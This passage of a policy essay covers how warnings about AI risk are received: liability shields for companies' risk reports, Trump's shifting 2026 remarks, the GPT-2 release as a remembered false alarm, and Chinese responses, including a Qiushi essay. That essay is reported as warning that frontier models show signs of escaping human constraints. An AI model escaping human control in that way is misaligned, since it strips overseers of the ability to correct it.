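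Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting some kinds of candour. To avoid discouraging repairs, California already stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Legislators could give similar protection to AI companies' internal risk assessments and incident reports, while leaving the companies liable for what they did. But plaintiffs would then lose some of their best evidence, including the kind of ignored warning that makes a case like California's strong.

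### Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. His position then shifted, but not consistently. On 4 October, a few days after signing the White House accord with six companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

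So Trump came to accept that there was something to manage but still rejected laws that would force companies to manage it. The warnings may have influenced him, but so may the break-ins and the polls. An AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders found, just before the last month of the midterm campaign, that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. His own voters were less worried than most. In a poll taken within a week of the hoax remark, 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

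Some of the disbelief also comes from the industry's own history. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, and people who think AI companies exaggerate have brought it up ever since. OpenAI did show restraint, and the delay may have been sensible given what it knew, but the public remembers it as a false alarm.

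In at least one field, false alarms have made people respond less to warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent tornado warnings had been false. Warnings about superintelligence differ because nobody can yet show that they are false. A tornado warning can be checked the same afternoon, but a 10 per cent chance of disaster within a decade is consistent with nine years without one.

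That leaves people to judge the warning by how the person giving it behaves. Someone who hears a company warn every year that AI may soon be uncontrollable, and sees it release a stronger model every few months, could fairly conclude that the company doesn't mean what it says. If this is how trust declines, a delay like Anthropic's should restore some of it, and another warning essay without a delay should reduce it a little further.

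### How the warnings were received in China

Chinese scientists were among the first to sign the 2023 extinction statement, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the Global Times saw Amodei's essay as part of an effort to contain China, while Trump called talk of such risks a hoax designed to help China.

Two months later a more authoritative publication, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, ran *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.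 The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

Crediting American executives' warnings for the Qiushi essay would be a stretch, because its author could have drawn on the summer's break-ins or on Chinese researchers' own work. An essay in a party journal also shows what officials may safely say, which doesn't establish what the government will do. Chinese leaders have reasons to look responsible while American politicians argue among themselves.

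Still, the sequence suggests that a claim about danger can spread even among people who reject the person making it. Chinese officials can worry about AI systems escaping control without trusting Amodei, since the party has its own strong reasons to dislike anything it can't control. American negotiators might therefore get further by starting from the Qiushi essay than from anything written in San Francisco, but they would still need to offer terms that don't look like a way to keep China behind.
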